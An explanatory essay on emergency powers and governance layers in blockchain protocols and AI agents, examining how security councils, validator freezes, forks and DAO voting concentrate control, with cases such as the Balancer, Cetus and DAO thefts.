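# Decentralisation and oversight in governance layers for automated systems: how added control can centralise power

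## What is a governance layer, and when is it centralised?

A governance layer is the set of people, rules and software that can monitor, restrict, correct or change an automated system from outside its ordinary operation. Blockchain protocols usually have one, as do AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The people who control the layer can stop a theft or a malfunction, but they can generally use the same means to stop an honest user. How worrying this power is depends on how many people are needed to use it, whether they are independent of one another, and what users can do if they object.

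On 3 November 2025, at about 7:40 UTC according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), an attacker began draining pools of money at Balancer, an exchange run by programs on several blockchains, by exploiting the way those programs rounded numbers. Balancer's team froze the newer pools about 20 minutes after the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*, but its power to pause the older ones had expired, and the attacker kept emptying them. Should the power to stop the attack on those pools have belonged to the company, a committee, the people who run the blockchains, or nobody?

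*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) explains that Balancer deliberately let the power to pause its pools expire after a fixed window, so that the pools would eventually become unalterable. Brener and colleagues put the loss from the attack at over $120 million across Balancer and copies of its code. The security firm BlockSec found that the inability to pause made the incident worse and let copycat attackers in.

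Balancer's programs are smart contracts. *Smart contracts* (De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, 2021) defines the term as code deployed in a blockchain environment. Such a program can hold assets, and it runs as written unless someone has the power to change or pause it. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in common. The operators of those computers, called validators, help decide which transactions are added. A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions separately and relies on another chain, usually Ethereum, for security.

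Among the people above the programs, the operator is the company or team that runs a system day to day, whether or not it has formal governing power. A security council is a named group with emergency powers, meaning it can pause, freeze, reverse or upgrade the system outside the ordinary procedure. It usually acts through a multisig, an account that can make transactions only when k of its n keyholders sign. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members, usually token holders, decide by votes recorded on a blockchain. Definitions of a DAO vary, as the glossary entry *Decentralised autonomous organisation* shows. One popular platform's definition requires "no central governing body", so a DAO that gives emergency powers to a council arguably no longer meets it.

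An AI agent runs on computers that its operator owns or rents, not on a network of validators, so its governance layer often begins as a single company.

### Five powers

The term "kill switch" covers very different powers. After the Balancer theft, different parties used at least five of them. Elem and Talmon, as well as Rekt, record who used which.

| Power | Who used it after the theft | Whom it touches | What undoing it takes |
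|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Hypernative, a monitoring firm, detected the attack | Nobody directly | Nothing |
| Pausing | Balancer's team froze its newer pools; Berachain's validators halted their whole chain | Every user of the part that stops | Lifting the pause, though missed trades and withdrawals stay missed |
| Blocking one party | Polygon's validators refused the attacker's transactions | The account on the list, rightly or wrongly | Taking the account off the list |
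| Reversing | Gnosis Chain recovered a reported $9.4 million | Whoever holds the money now, and everyone who relied on the record | A second reversal, if the money is still there |
| Changing the rules | Sonic Labs deployed a new mechanism that froze the attacker's accounts and zeroed their balances | Every user from then on | Another change, by whoever now holds the power |

Seeing what a system does seems the mildest of these powers, and on a public blockchain everyone has it. It is more of a concern when only one party has it, as an operator may with an AI agent's logs, because nobody else can then check whether a pause was warranted.

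Elem and Talmon rank the scope of a pause, meaning how much it stops, in five levels: the whole network, one asset across all its holders, one protocol, one feature of a protocol, and one account. Older institutions grade their pauses in a similar way. Alston, Killian and David point out in *Killswitch Protocols* that a stock exchange can suspend trading in a single share or in everything.

Reversing often depends on an earlier freeze. On Gnosis Chain, the board that runs the bridge to other chains first halted outflows of the main tokens. About a month later, the chain recovered the frozen money through a hard fork, a change of rules that validators must accept to stay on the same chain. The fork could not have recovered the money if the attacker had already moved it off the chain.

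The power to change the rules is the broadest because it can create or remove the others. According to L2BEAT's *Stages update*, an administrator on the rollup ZKsync Era can install a filter that rejects transactions by sender, destination, value or content, and the security council or the DAO can in principle remove it through an upgrade. In Sonic's case, by contrast, a rule change created a freezing power.

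The usual restraint on rule changes is a timelock, an enforced delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. In OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, a proposer schedules the change, which starts a timer. A canceller can call the change off while it waits, and an executor can carry it out only after the timer ends. During the delay, users who dislike the change can leave or lobby the cancellers. A proposal to shorten the delay for future changes must also wait out the current delay.

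L2BEAT, a website that grades rollups, bases its grades partly on who controls a rollup and how long users have to leave before an unwanted upgrade. *The Stages Framework* runs from Stage 0, where a central party may control everything, to Stage 2, where the code governs and a security council may intervene immediately only for errors that the chain itself can detect. At Stage 1, anyone outside the council who upgrades the rollup must give users at least 7 days to leave. At Stage 2, users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted upgrade. The Stage 1 rule exempts the council because a week's delay would keep it from stopping a theft in progress.

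### Many machines, few deciders

In 2017, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, distinguished three things the word "decentralisation" can describe: a network's physical architecture, its logical data model or its power structure. *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an article from the venture capital firm a16z, reports this distinction and argues that the word should apply only to power structure, since computer science already has "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for networks of well-spread machines. That seems right, but power structure itself includes several things that don't always go together in practice: how many people decide, how independent they are, and whether users can leave.

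Counting a system's machines is the easiest way to measure its decentralisation, but probably the least informative. Open Privacy's *What is Decentralization?* (2018) observes that a system can be centralised even when dozens of independent organisations run its computers around the world. Its test is whether a participant can resist coercion and still function as part of the system. For example, a Stage 0 rollup relies on Ethereum and all of Ethereum's validators, but one company may be able to rewrite the rollup.

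A large number of deciders is better evidence of decentralisation, but it does not prove that they decide independently. Polygon's validators are separate parties, yet they refused the attacker's transactions together, which Rekt attributes to coordination rather than to the code. Each validator may have considered the case on its merits and judged it well, but the result for the attacker would have been much the same if one company had decided.

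A system can let users leave while being hardly decentralised in any other way, and someone other than its operators may still be able to stop them from leaving. dYdX v3 was a rollup for a single exchange, and L2BEAT graded it Stage 1 because its operators could not block withdrawals even by shutting down completely. But the only asset on it was USDC, a dollar token that Circle issues and can freeze, so Circle could have stopped any user from withdrawing. L2BEAT responded by separating the power of a rollup's operators from the power of those who control the tokens and applications on it. This is a sensible way to grade rollups, but it does not help a user who cannot withdraw their money.

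### How many can act, and how many can block

A multisig sets exactly how many members it takes to make a decision. In a k-of-n multisig, any k of the n signers can act. Blocking takes at least n − k + 1 signers, because only then are fewer than k left to sign. The 9-of-12 council over the rollup Arbitrum needs nine members to act and four to block. The 2-of-5 council that the trading protocol Drift had needed two to act and four to block.

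The number of members needed to act and the number needed to block action always add up to n + 1. Each extra signature that a council requires for action therefore reduces by one the number of people needed to prevent it, so no choice of k makes a council of a given size both hard to abuse and hard to obstruct. At one extreme, Alston and colleagues describe Toyota plants where any worker on the assembly line could stop the line, so one person could act and blocking that action took everyone. At the other extreme, a council that must be unanimous gives every member a veto.

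The last two columns below give rough probabilities, calculated by applying a 10% failure chance to the formula. That figure comes from a model Buterin published in May 2025, in which each council member fails independently. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin highlights risk of weak proof systems in Ethereum Layer-2 rollout*, failing can mean either signing something false or not signing at all. The wrongful-action column treats every failure as a bad signature, and the paralysis column treats every failure as a missing one.

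| Council | Needed to act | Needed to block | Chance of wrongful action | Chance of paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 6-of-8 | 6 | 3 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 26 |
| 9-of-12 | 9 | 4 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 39 |
| 13-of-13 | 13 | 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 3 in 4 |

Councils with the same percentage threshold can produce different results. Both 6-of-8 and 9-of-12 councils require 75% approval. In the discussion of Optimism's *Security Council*, one commenter preferred 6-of-8, arguing that a larger group scattered across time zones would be slower to assemble. The figures in the table slightly favour 9-of-12. But the case that matters is an emergency at a bad hour, and if 40% of members are asleep or travelling at the time, the chance of paralysis is about 68% for 6-of-8 and 77% for 9-of-12, so the commenter is right.

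These results assume that council members are independent, but in real councils they rarely are. Buterin acknowledges in the same post, *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), that members can collude, or that the same coercion or hack can compromise all of them. Suppose all twelve members of a 9-of-12 council use signing devices from one supplier, and there is a 10% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker sign with any of them. The chance of wrongful action is then at least 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 6 million in the table. Adding members who use the same device does not reduce this risk.

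A shared employer causes a similar problem. If five of the twelve members work for one firm, the firm can block any decision alone and needs only four outsiders to act. To limit this, L2BEAT's framework requires at least eight members and a 75% threshold, and it counts several addresses that belong to one entity as a single member. Base's *Security Council* documentation also lists a requirement that a group large enough to block must come from outside the rollup's main operator. On a 9-of-12 council that means four outsiders, so the operator can have at most eight signatures, which is enough to block any decision but not to act alone.

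Council members' reliance on shared information is harder to count. *Trillion Dollar Security*, a page on Ethereum's own website, reports that users routinely approve transactions blindly, because wallets often show them raw code or a shortened address instead of a readable description of what the transaction will do. The page is about users in general, but council members also rely on what a screen shows them. If twelve honest people in twelve countries sign because one engineer told them the transaction was routine, the council has in effect exercised one person's judgement, and L2BEAT's rules on companies and jurisdictions would not detect this.

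### Safety and liveness

A council protects two properties that distributed computing calls safety and liveness. Safety means that bad things do not happen, such as a theft or an invalid entry in the record. Liveness means that good things keep happening, above all that transactions eventually go through. According to Elem and Talmon, emergency powers typically improve safety by restricting what the system can do, which reduces liveness. The halt of Berachain prevented theft while it lasted, but it also prevented honest users from trading or withdrawing.

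A high threshold makes wrongful action unlikely, but it favours safety only where doing nothing is harmless. L2BEAT's analysis of OP Mainnet, a large rollup, describes a case where inaction could cause harm. OP Mainnet reports its balances to Ethereum in periodic summaries, which anyone could challenge. In case that system had a bug, the OP Foundation could switch to a mode in which only the foundation proposed and challenged summaries. A security council could then overturn a false summary within seven days if 10 of its 13 members agreed. L2BEAT set out a hypothetical attack in which the foundation switches modes, bribes four council members to do nothing, proposes a false summary, waits a week and takes all the funds in the bridge. Because the council had to act to protect users, raising the threshold would have made theft easier, and with a 13-of-13 council one bribe would be enough. L2BEAT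 decided that the design did not qualify for Stage 1.

The same weakness affected liveness in the rollup Scroll. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* notes that a small multisig could pause the chain indefinitely and that only a majority of the security council could restart it, so a minority large enough to block the restart could keep everyone's funds frozen. Scroll responded by giving a minority of the council the power to lift a pause. L2BEAT generally requires pauses by anyone other than the council to expire automatically, with a cooling-off period before the next one, so that the chain restarts even if the council doesn't act.

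## Why does adding control concentrate power?

Adding a control to an automated system lets someone use it. This doesn't have to concentrate power, since thousands of users could in principle share the control, but in practice a handful of people tend to end up with it. Some of the pressures behind this reduce the number of people who decide, while others give the same people more to decide.

### Rules cannot cover every case

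Economists first made this argument about companies. Ronald Coase in 1937, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, linked the existence of firms to the difficulty of writing complete contracts. No contract with a worker or supplier can cover everything that might happen. Someone has to decide what to do in the cases it leaves out, and a firm settles in advance who that will be.

Sirio Aramonte, Wenqian Huang and Andreas Schrimpf applied this reasoning to blockchains in *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), an article for the Bank for International Settlements about decentralised finance (DeFi), which is trading, lending and investment through smart contracts. They concluded that full decentralisation is an illusion because nobody can write code that covers every contingency, a problem they called "algorithm incompleteness". Every DeFi platform therefore has some central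 way of setting priorities and deciding what the code leaves open. Typically, holders of governance tokens, often the platform's own developers, vote on proposals much as shareholders do.

In June 2022, one account on the lending protocol Solend had grown so large that its failure could have made the whole protocol unviable, and the team planned to use emergency powers to take control of the account. Token holders had one day to vote on the plan, according to Wilkins (2022) in *Governance of “Decentralised” Finance*, a speech she gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Solend reversed the plan after an angry reaction.

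The BIS argument shows that someone must decide unforeseen cases, but not that it must be a small group. A vote of all Solend users would have filled the gap in its rules just as well, if there had been time to hold a proper one.

### Emergencies favour small groups

A thief can empty a pool of money in minutes. Every extra approval needed to respond tends to add delay, because the group must wait for the slowest member whose approval it needs. A designer who wants to stop thefts will therefore require few approvals, from people who are easy to reach and already know the system, and those people usually work for the operator.

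Wilkins explains that an ordinary change on the blockchain Tezos passes through five periods of about two weeks each. Balancer's team needed about 20 minutes to freeze its newer pools. Even enthusiastic voters could not act that quickly through a process like Tezos's, so many DeFi teams keep the power to step in on their own.

Opening a decision to more people can also let an attacker take part in it. Alston and colleagues contrast nuclear launch codes, which an enemy can use only by subverting or coercing someone, with shares in a public company, which an enemy can buy. Governance tokens are like the shares. In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to get a majority of the Beanstalk protocol's governance tokens. According to Wilkins, the attacker then passed a malicious proposal and got away with about $77 million.

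Some protocols, such as the lender Compound, guard against this with a timelock, which delays changes after voters approve them. But the delay also makes voting too slow to stop a theft, so a protocol with a timelock has a reason to give a small group emergency powers.

### The power to repair is the power to do almost anything

Suppose the team behind a lending protocol wants only the power to fix bugs. It cannot list the permitted fixes in advance, because it does not know what the bugs will be. Permission only to freeze would not let the team correct a balance that a bug has made wrong, while permission to correct balances would let it change anyone's balance. The usual solution is a power to replace the code, and new code can do almost anything, including sending the deposits to whoever wrote it. This gives the same number of keyholders much more power.

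Attackers add to this pressure by exploiting the limits of narrow powers. After the Balancer theft, the security firm GoPlus claimed that the attacker had moved about $3 million out of a frozen account on Sonic because the freeze covered only the chain's own token (Protos, *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*). The obvious remedy is a power to freeze every token, which can easily outlast the emergency that prompted it.

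This argument is much stronger for repair than for containment (stopping further loss from an attack that has begun). Someone can pause a protocol without understanding the fault or being able to rewrite anything. A team that wants both abilities could give them to different people, but those who can make repairs could still do almost anything.

### Reviewers depend on the people they review

Outside reviewers seem to be only a partial remedy for this. An operator that needs their approval can't act alone, but its engineers usually find the fault, write the fix and explain both. The reviewers receive one account of the problem, one proposed solution and often a deadline. They can refuse, but refusing leaves the fault in place, and few of them could write a rival fix in time.

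Changing the voting system does little about this. One proposal is quadratic voting, in which the cost in tokens is the square of the number of votes, so two votes cost 4 tokens and three cost 9. A holder of 10,000 tokens would get 100 votes instead of 10,000. Wilkins accepts that this would weaken large holders, but points out that only insiders who are expert programmers can really engage with proposed changes to a protocol. Only a few core developers have the "commit keys" that let them put agreed changes into the code.

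The sociologist Robert Michels described a similar dependence in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because parties so committed to democracy should have been the least likely to be ruled by a few. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle everything in meetings, so it appoints delegates and paid officials. The officials become skilled in law, finance and procedure, and they run the party's newspapers and treasury. Members come to depend on them, and most members do not attend meetings anyway. By then the officials rely on their jobs for a living and have the means to keep them. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

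"Law" is too strong a word. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other, so members had a rival set of leaders who understood the work and were ready to take over. Reviewers of a blockchain protocol would need something similar, such as a second team of engineers who do not depend on the first for pay or information. A second team is expensive, and many protocols struggle to pay for one good team.

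### Few token holders vote

Reading a proposal takes time, and a small holder's vote almost never changes the result. Most small holders therefore ignore the vote or give their voting power to a delegate. The votes cast come mainly from large holders and popular delegates, who can decide the outcome even when anyone may take part.

Voters may struggle to keep up as the number of proposals grows. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, examined 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. Up to about nine proposals in a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals was associated with roughly 11% more active voters. Above that level, the same increase was associated with only about 6% more. In the median case, the three largest voters cast 89% of the quarter's votes. Tchuente does not claim that the number of proposals caused the change, since busy quarters may also involve a bitter dispute or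 a fight over the treasury. But the pattern is what one would expect if voters were running out of attention.

Rules that protect a vote can also shrink the electorate. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. Of these, 36 require token holders to register before voting, partly so that tokens in the DAO's own treasury, or tokens that staff have not yet earned, cannot be used to vote. Ordinary holders have to register as well, and in 32 of the 36 DAOs they had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. In 15, registering means locking the tokens up for a set period, during which the holder cannot sell them.

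Eligible holders had about 63% of the tokens issued by Uniswap, a large exchange, but only 19% of all issued tokens were registered. Even if every registered token were used in a vote, holders of just under 10% of all tokens could win it. Some unregistered holders would not have voted anyway, so these figures do not measure how much the registration rule itself reduces turnout.

Delegation was meant to help people who lack the time to vote, but it concentrates their votes among a few delegates. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal voting power and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient exceeded 0.94 in every DAO measured and reached 0.99 in Compound, Uniswap and the naming service ENS. A coefficient this high does not necessarily mean that one person can decide a vote. If 100 delegates shared all the votes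 equally and 9,900 other holders had none, the coefficient would also be 0.99, but winning a vote would take 51 delegates.

A measure of who wins votes is therefore more useful than a measure of inequality. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, which found that voters who each held more than 5% of the total vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. At most 19 voters can exceed 5% on any one proposal, so small groups decide most of them.

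Even this may understate the problem, because separate voters can follow the same leader. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) criticises measures of decentralisation that count only the tokens each person owns. In one of its examples, large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can force a "no" vote.

### Oversight has fixed costs

Monitoring, audits, legal advice and a paid council cost a small operator nearly as much as a large one. If they cost $1 million a year, an operator with $200 million in revenue spends 0.5% of it on them, while one with $2 million spends half. The small operator may have to close, sell itself to a rival or pay a larger firm to provide the controls. Its users then come under the control of a bigger company, even though the rules applied equally to everyone.

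The BIS article makes the same argument about validators. On many blockchains, validators stake (lock up) coins for a chance to add the next batch of transactions and earn a reward. According to the article, a validator's operating costs are mostly fixed, so a validator with more coins earns more for nearly the same outlay. Wilkins cites a study of the ten largest blockchains of this kind by market value, on which the top ten validators held between 23% and 88% of the staked coins.

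Fixed costs may not explain all of that. The BIS paper also notes that many blockchains gave a large part of their first coins to insiders. Those insiders would have been large validators even if running a validator cost nothing. The evidence for compliance costs is even less direct. But when a rule requires the same equipment or the same number of council members from everyone, complying costs small operators proportionally more.

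### How many blockchains can freeze an account?

Voting records show who makes ordinary decisions on a blockchain. On some blockchains, someone can also freeze accounts. The exchange Bybit had its security lab check for this power in the code of 166 blockchains it supports. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) identifies 16 with a working freeze and 19 more that could add one. The lab began the work after the blockchain Sui froze $162 million of stolen money in May 2025.

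The analysts first studied Sui's freezing feature by hand. They then wrote instructions for an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, and refined them until the model detected it accurately. They ran the model on all 166 blockchains and reviewed its findings themselves. The 16 blockchains use three methods.

| Method | Blockchains | Where the list of blocked accounts is | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written into the code | 5, including BNB Chain and VeChain | In public code | Validators install new software |
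| Settings file | 10, including Sui and Aptos | In files that only validators, the foundation and core developers can see | Validators edit the file and restart |
| Smart contract | 1, HECO | On the blockchain | An administrator, typically a multisig, sends a transaction |

The settings file is the most worrying for users, because they can't see who is on the list. Sui had included the feature since April 2023, but the public learned of it only when Sui used it two years later, according to Bybit. Aptos, a blockchain with related technology, added its own version within weeks.

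Bybit is open about the model's mistakes. The Symbol blockchain lets users refuse tokens from particular accounts, and the model misclassified this feature as a power to freeze anyone. The lab at first found no freezing mechanism on Plume because it had checked only one of two collections of code. Bybit writes that the mechanism was in the other one, but Plume appears on neither of its final lists.

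The figure of 19 needs more caution than the figure of 16. Most of the 19 belong to a family of blockchains called Cosmos, whose code contains a list of accounts that cannot take part in ordinary transfers. The list is meant to protect the software's own accounts. Validators could together create a power to freeze a thief's account by adding it to the list, but this would take further programming and a hard fork. None of these blockchains had done this, so nobody has that power today.

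But the scan also understates the power to intervene. Polygon, Berachain and Sonic were among the 166 blockchains scanned and are on neither list, yet validators or developers stepped in on all three after the Balancer theft. The scan also did not cover the power of a company such as Circle to freeze its own token on someone else's blockchain. The Balancer case supports the argument of Armin Reiter of A31 Labs, quoted by Protos, that any blockchain can add freezing and that the real difference is whether its validators would accept it.

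VeChain, one of the 16, rejected its classification and denied that it had ever operated a "hidden" freezing feature (The Cryptonomist, 2025). According to Protos, VeChain maintains that its community approved a one-time list after a theft in 2019. It accepts that its software lets validators reject transactions from listed accounts once governance has enabled this, but says that no party can freeze funds alone.

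On 13 December 2019, someone stole 1.1 billion VET, the VeChain blockchain's token, from the VeChain Foundation's wallet. Wan (2019), in *How VeChain Cryptocurrency Was Able to Track and Freeze $6.1M*, reports that a steering committee passed a motion on 18 December to approach the chain's validators about an emergency patch. The validators voted for it and blocked 469 accounts holding about 727 million VET. CryptoSlate's *VeChain hack aftermath* dates the patch to two days after the theft, before the motion. Both sources agree that the validators voted, but according to CryptoSlate, the accounts were blocked before the vote of all token holders on whether to destroy the frozen tokens.

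Bybit and VeChain disagree partly about a definition. Bybit's introduction describes freezing as something a foundation does to a user. VeChain's complaint is fair by that description, and Elem and Talmon also class its blocklist as a decision by governance, not by keyholders. But Bybit later defines the power as one that a foundation "or governance group" can use, and VeChain's own account fits that definition. "Community" also suggests a broader group than a committee and a set of validators. Still, they voted openly on a public list, which gave other users more to examine and challenge than Sui's private files did.

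### The power nobody admits to having

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which the American feminist Jo Freeman first gave as a talk in 1970, challenges the assumption made so far that a system without formal controls has little power to concentrate. Freeman was writing about women's liberation groups that refused to have leaders or formal rules. She argued that an elite forms in such a group when some members are friends who talk between meetings. These friends share information, listen to one another more than to outsiders and arrive with their minds made up. Because the group insists that it has no leaders, its members have no way to choose or remove them.

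Freeman wanted groups to choose democratically who has authority for each task, and to hold those people responsible for how they use it. She also thought groups should spread authority among several people, rotate it and share information widely. On her view, creating a formal power can leave power in a group less concentrated than it was before.

Bitcoin gives her argument some support, since it has no security council or emergency key. In 2018 a few of its developers learned of a bug that could let an attacker disrupt the network or create coins beyond the fixed limit of 21 million. Wilkins recounts that they disclosed the risk of disruption but kept the more serious danger secret until the fix was ready three days later. This was probably wise, since full disclosure would have told attackers how to create coins. But a few people had decided what everyone else could know about the fix,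 and Bitcoin had no formal procedure for choosing them or holding them to account.

Informal leaders face limits. When Ethereum changed the way its validators work in 2022, the Ethereum Foundation coordinated the project and Vitalik Buterin had great influence, but he could not decide alone. Wilkins points out that the change would have failed if too few holders had staked their coins on the new system. Ethereum's leaders could propose and persuade, but they needed many other people to act, so they had much less power than someone with a key that is enough on its own to change the system.

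A new power can also weaken an existing one if the two are held by different people. Alston and colleagues describe the Superset Trust, whose trustees can withdraw consent to data use for all its members at once. One user leaving a large platform makes no difference to it, but thousands leaving together might. The trust therefore gives its trustees power over members' data while reducing the platform's.

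Whether a formal control concentrates power therefore depends on who could do the same thing before. Suppose three founders can rewrite a protocol with a shared key. If they destroy the key and give its powers to a 9-of-12 council made up mostly of outsiders, more people must agree before anyone can rewrite the code, and Freeman's argument holds. Now suppose a blockchain has a hundred independent validators, none of whom can freeze an account alone. If it gives a 2-of-5 council the power to freeze accounts, two people can do what previously took the agreement of many, however open the council is.

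Real cases often fall between these two. Founders may keep a second key, choose the council's members, or write every fix it approves. Users then have a council they can name and question, which improves on Freeman's hidden elite, but the founders may still be making the decisions.

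## How have decentralised systems used emergency powers?

Those who stepped in after thefts from decentralised systems have ranged from a whole community of users to a single company. Elem and Talmon divide the record into four periods: improvised forks and blocklists from 2016 to 2020, administrators' keys and validator halts in 2021 and 2022, circuit breakers and emergency "war rooms" in 2023, and formal bodies such as security councils since 2024. The older methods are still in use. Validators again halted chains and blocked accounts in 2025, and companies using their own keys carried out most of the freezes after the Binance theft of October 2026.

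| Case | Loss | Who decided | How long it took | Who else was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, June 2016 | About 3.6 million ether | Ethereum's developers, miners and users | 33 days | Everyone on Ethereum, which split in two |
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | $570 million, most of which never left the chain | Validators | Hours | Every user while the chain stood still |
| Cetus, May 2025 | $220 million | Sui's validators, then a vote by stake | Hours for the freeze, about a week for the vote | Cetus users, who waited for the vote |
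| Balancer, November 2025 | Over $120 million, including copies of its code | Balancer's team, for the newer pools | About 20 minutes from the first alert | Everyone with money in the paused pools |
| StakeWise, November 2025 | Part of the Balancer theft, of which StakeWise recovered $20.7 million | A multisig of seven stakeholders | The same day | Nobody directly |
| Flow, December 2025 | $3.9 million | Validators and a council | Hours for the halt, days for the repair | Every user during the halt, then 1,060 accounts |
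| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Tether, Circle and other token issuers | 30 minutes, by Tether's account | Anyone who had received the stolen tokens |

### The whole community

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on a smart contract, and in mid-2016 it held about 14% of all ether, Ethereum's currency. When an investor withdrew, the contract sent the ether and then reduced the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker used a program that triggered another withdrawal each time ether arrived, before the contract had updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

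The attacker could not yet spend the ether because it had gone into an offshoot of the fund, and the fund's rules blocked withdrawals from the offshoot for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners, who then did the job validators do now, should refuse any transaction that moved the money. They dropped the idea after researchers found that attackers could use the new rule to clog the network cheaply. The developers then wrote a hard fork, which took effect on 20 July and moved the ether to a new contract where investors could claim it back.

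Elem and Talmon class the fork as a community decision, and no keyholder could have imposed it. But Ethereum had no procedure for making one. In an informal vote weighted by ether, 87% favoured the fork, but the voters held less than 6% of all ether, and one address accounted for about a quarter of the support. The fork prevailed because most miners, exchanges and users installed the new software.

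Some objectors kept running the old software, and on their chain, which became known as Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the ether. The objectors argued that investors had accepted a contract that ran as written, and that undoing one transaction would bring demands to undo others. Supporters of the fork replied that nobody had knowingly agreed to a theft, and that a thief with over 4% of the currency would endanger a young network. Such demands followed, but Ethereum's community has resisted them. In 2018 it declined to fork again to release about 514,000 ether locked by a fault in the Parity wallet software.

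The split gave the dissenters a working copy of the system with their money still in it, which none of the later cases in the table did. A copy would be worth less today because so much of what people hold on Ethereum is a claim on a company. Before Ethereum changed its validator system in 2022, Circle announced that it would honour its dollar token only on the new version, so anyone who stayed on the old version would have held tokens they couldn't redeem.

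A 33-day decision was possible only because the fund's rules had locked up the money. The lending protocol Euler had no such delay and no administrator who could step in at once, and in March 2023 an attacker drained $197 million from it. Euler recovered the money by negotiating with the attacker. Elem and Talmon treat this as a sign that systems without fast emergency powers fall back on legal and social pressure.

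Communities have also been wary of giving themselves a formal emergency power. MakerDAO, the lending protocol now called Sky, had a module that let token holders shut down the whole system and return the collateral, but has since retired it. Elem and Talmon point to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and to the enormous work of unwinding everyone's positions. They found no major protocol that had fully shut down by vote during a crisis.

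### Validators

Validators can act faster than a whole community because there are fewer of them and they already coordinate software updates. In October 2022, an attacker exploited a bridge to take about $570 million in BNB Chain's own token, and the chain's validators responded by halting block production. BNB Chain estimated that $100 million to $110 million had already moved to other blockchains, so the halt probably kept most of the money from leaving. The halt also stopped every payment, trade and withdrawal on one of the busiest blockchains for several hours.

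Critics asked how decentralised a chain could be if someone could switch it off. BNB Chain had 26 active validators at the time, and its team described contacting them one by one to arrange the halt, which each could have refused. Elem and Talmon nevertheless list the halt under keyholders, the most concentrated of their three kinds of authority, and the validators' freeze on Sui under delegated bodies. This difference is hard to justify from the mechanism alone, since validators acted together without a prior vote in both cases.

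On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. About $58 million escaped, but validators froze the other $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two accounts.

The freeze kept the thief from spending the money but could not return it, because moving money out of an account normally requires the owner's signature. Cetus therefore asked for a vote on an upgrade that would move the money without that signature. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, and 90.9% of the stake voted in favour. The money went to a 4-of-6 multisig, with keyholders from Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec, for distribution to the victims.

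If the vote had come first, the thief would have had about a week to move the remaining $162 million, leaving voters little to decide. Freezing first also gave the reversible step to the smaller group. Validators can lift a mistaken freeze, with the owner losing only time, but a mistaken transfer is much harder to undo once the recipients have spent the money. It therefore makes sense to ask more people before making a transfer.

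But the order also meant that the freeze itself was never put to a vote. Rejecting the upgrade would not by itself have unfrozen the accounts, so voters were choosing between returning the money to its owners and leaving it stuck, which is an easy choice. The 90.9% is therefore strong evidence of support for the recovery but only weak evidence of support for the freeze.

The freeze also needed less support. A transaction on Sui requires approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with about a third can block any account. The Cetus theft was obvious and the victims were waiting, but in a less clear case, a minority of validators could freeze an account and leave its owner to find a majority willing to act. If the freeze had ended unless a vote renewed it, the validators would have had to find that majority instead.

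Gnosis Chain followed the same order after the Balancer theft, freezing funds in November 2025 and forking in December. The DAO's rescuers also did so in a sense, but the fund's own code had already frozen the money.

### Protocol teams and committees

The Balancer theft was a rough natural experiment on the effect of a pause, because two generations of pools had the same rounding error. The attacker drained the older generation, version 5, which Balancer could no longer pause, while the team contained the loss in version 6 by pausing it. The comparison is imperfect because the pools held different amounts and thieves choose their targets. In its post-mortem, cited by Elem and Talmon, Balancer put the theft at $94.8 million and the amount recovered or protected at $45.7 million.

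The dispute was about Balancer's promise that its older pools would become unalterable, not about an abuse of power. Balancer kept the promise, which also benefited the thief. Users who valued the promise could reasonably say that the system had worked as described, though most of those who lost money had presumably expected the code to be sound.

Freezing accounts did not always stop an attacker. Sonic Labs froze the accounts it suspected within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the funds. Many tokens let their owner sign a permit that allows a second account to move them. The freeze stopped the attacker's account from sending transactions, but permits signed by that account were still valid. The attacker signed permits and used another, unfrozen account to collect the tokens.

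StakeWise did much better with a broader power, recovering $20.7 million from the Balancer attacker without changing any other holder's balance. StakeWise issues osETH and osGNO, tokens that represent coins its users have staked, and the attacker's wallet held some of them. Its contracts have a "controller" role that can create and destroy these tokens. An emergency multisig used that role to destroy the attacker's tokens and issue replacements to an address that the StakeWise DAO controlled.

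The multisig had seven stakeholders, and StakeWise's core team was only one of them. That made it harder for the company to act alone, but osETH holders also saw that the seven could together empty a wallet without its owner's consent. StakeWise then started a vote to give up the power. This was a rare step, and it would remove the same defence against future thefts. It may have been easier to propose once the $20.7 million was safe.

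In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on Flow, a blockchain known for games and collectibles, and extracted about $3.9 million. Validators halted the network. Flow's developers at first planned to roll the chain back to a point before the attack, which would have erased legitimate transactions along with the attacker's.

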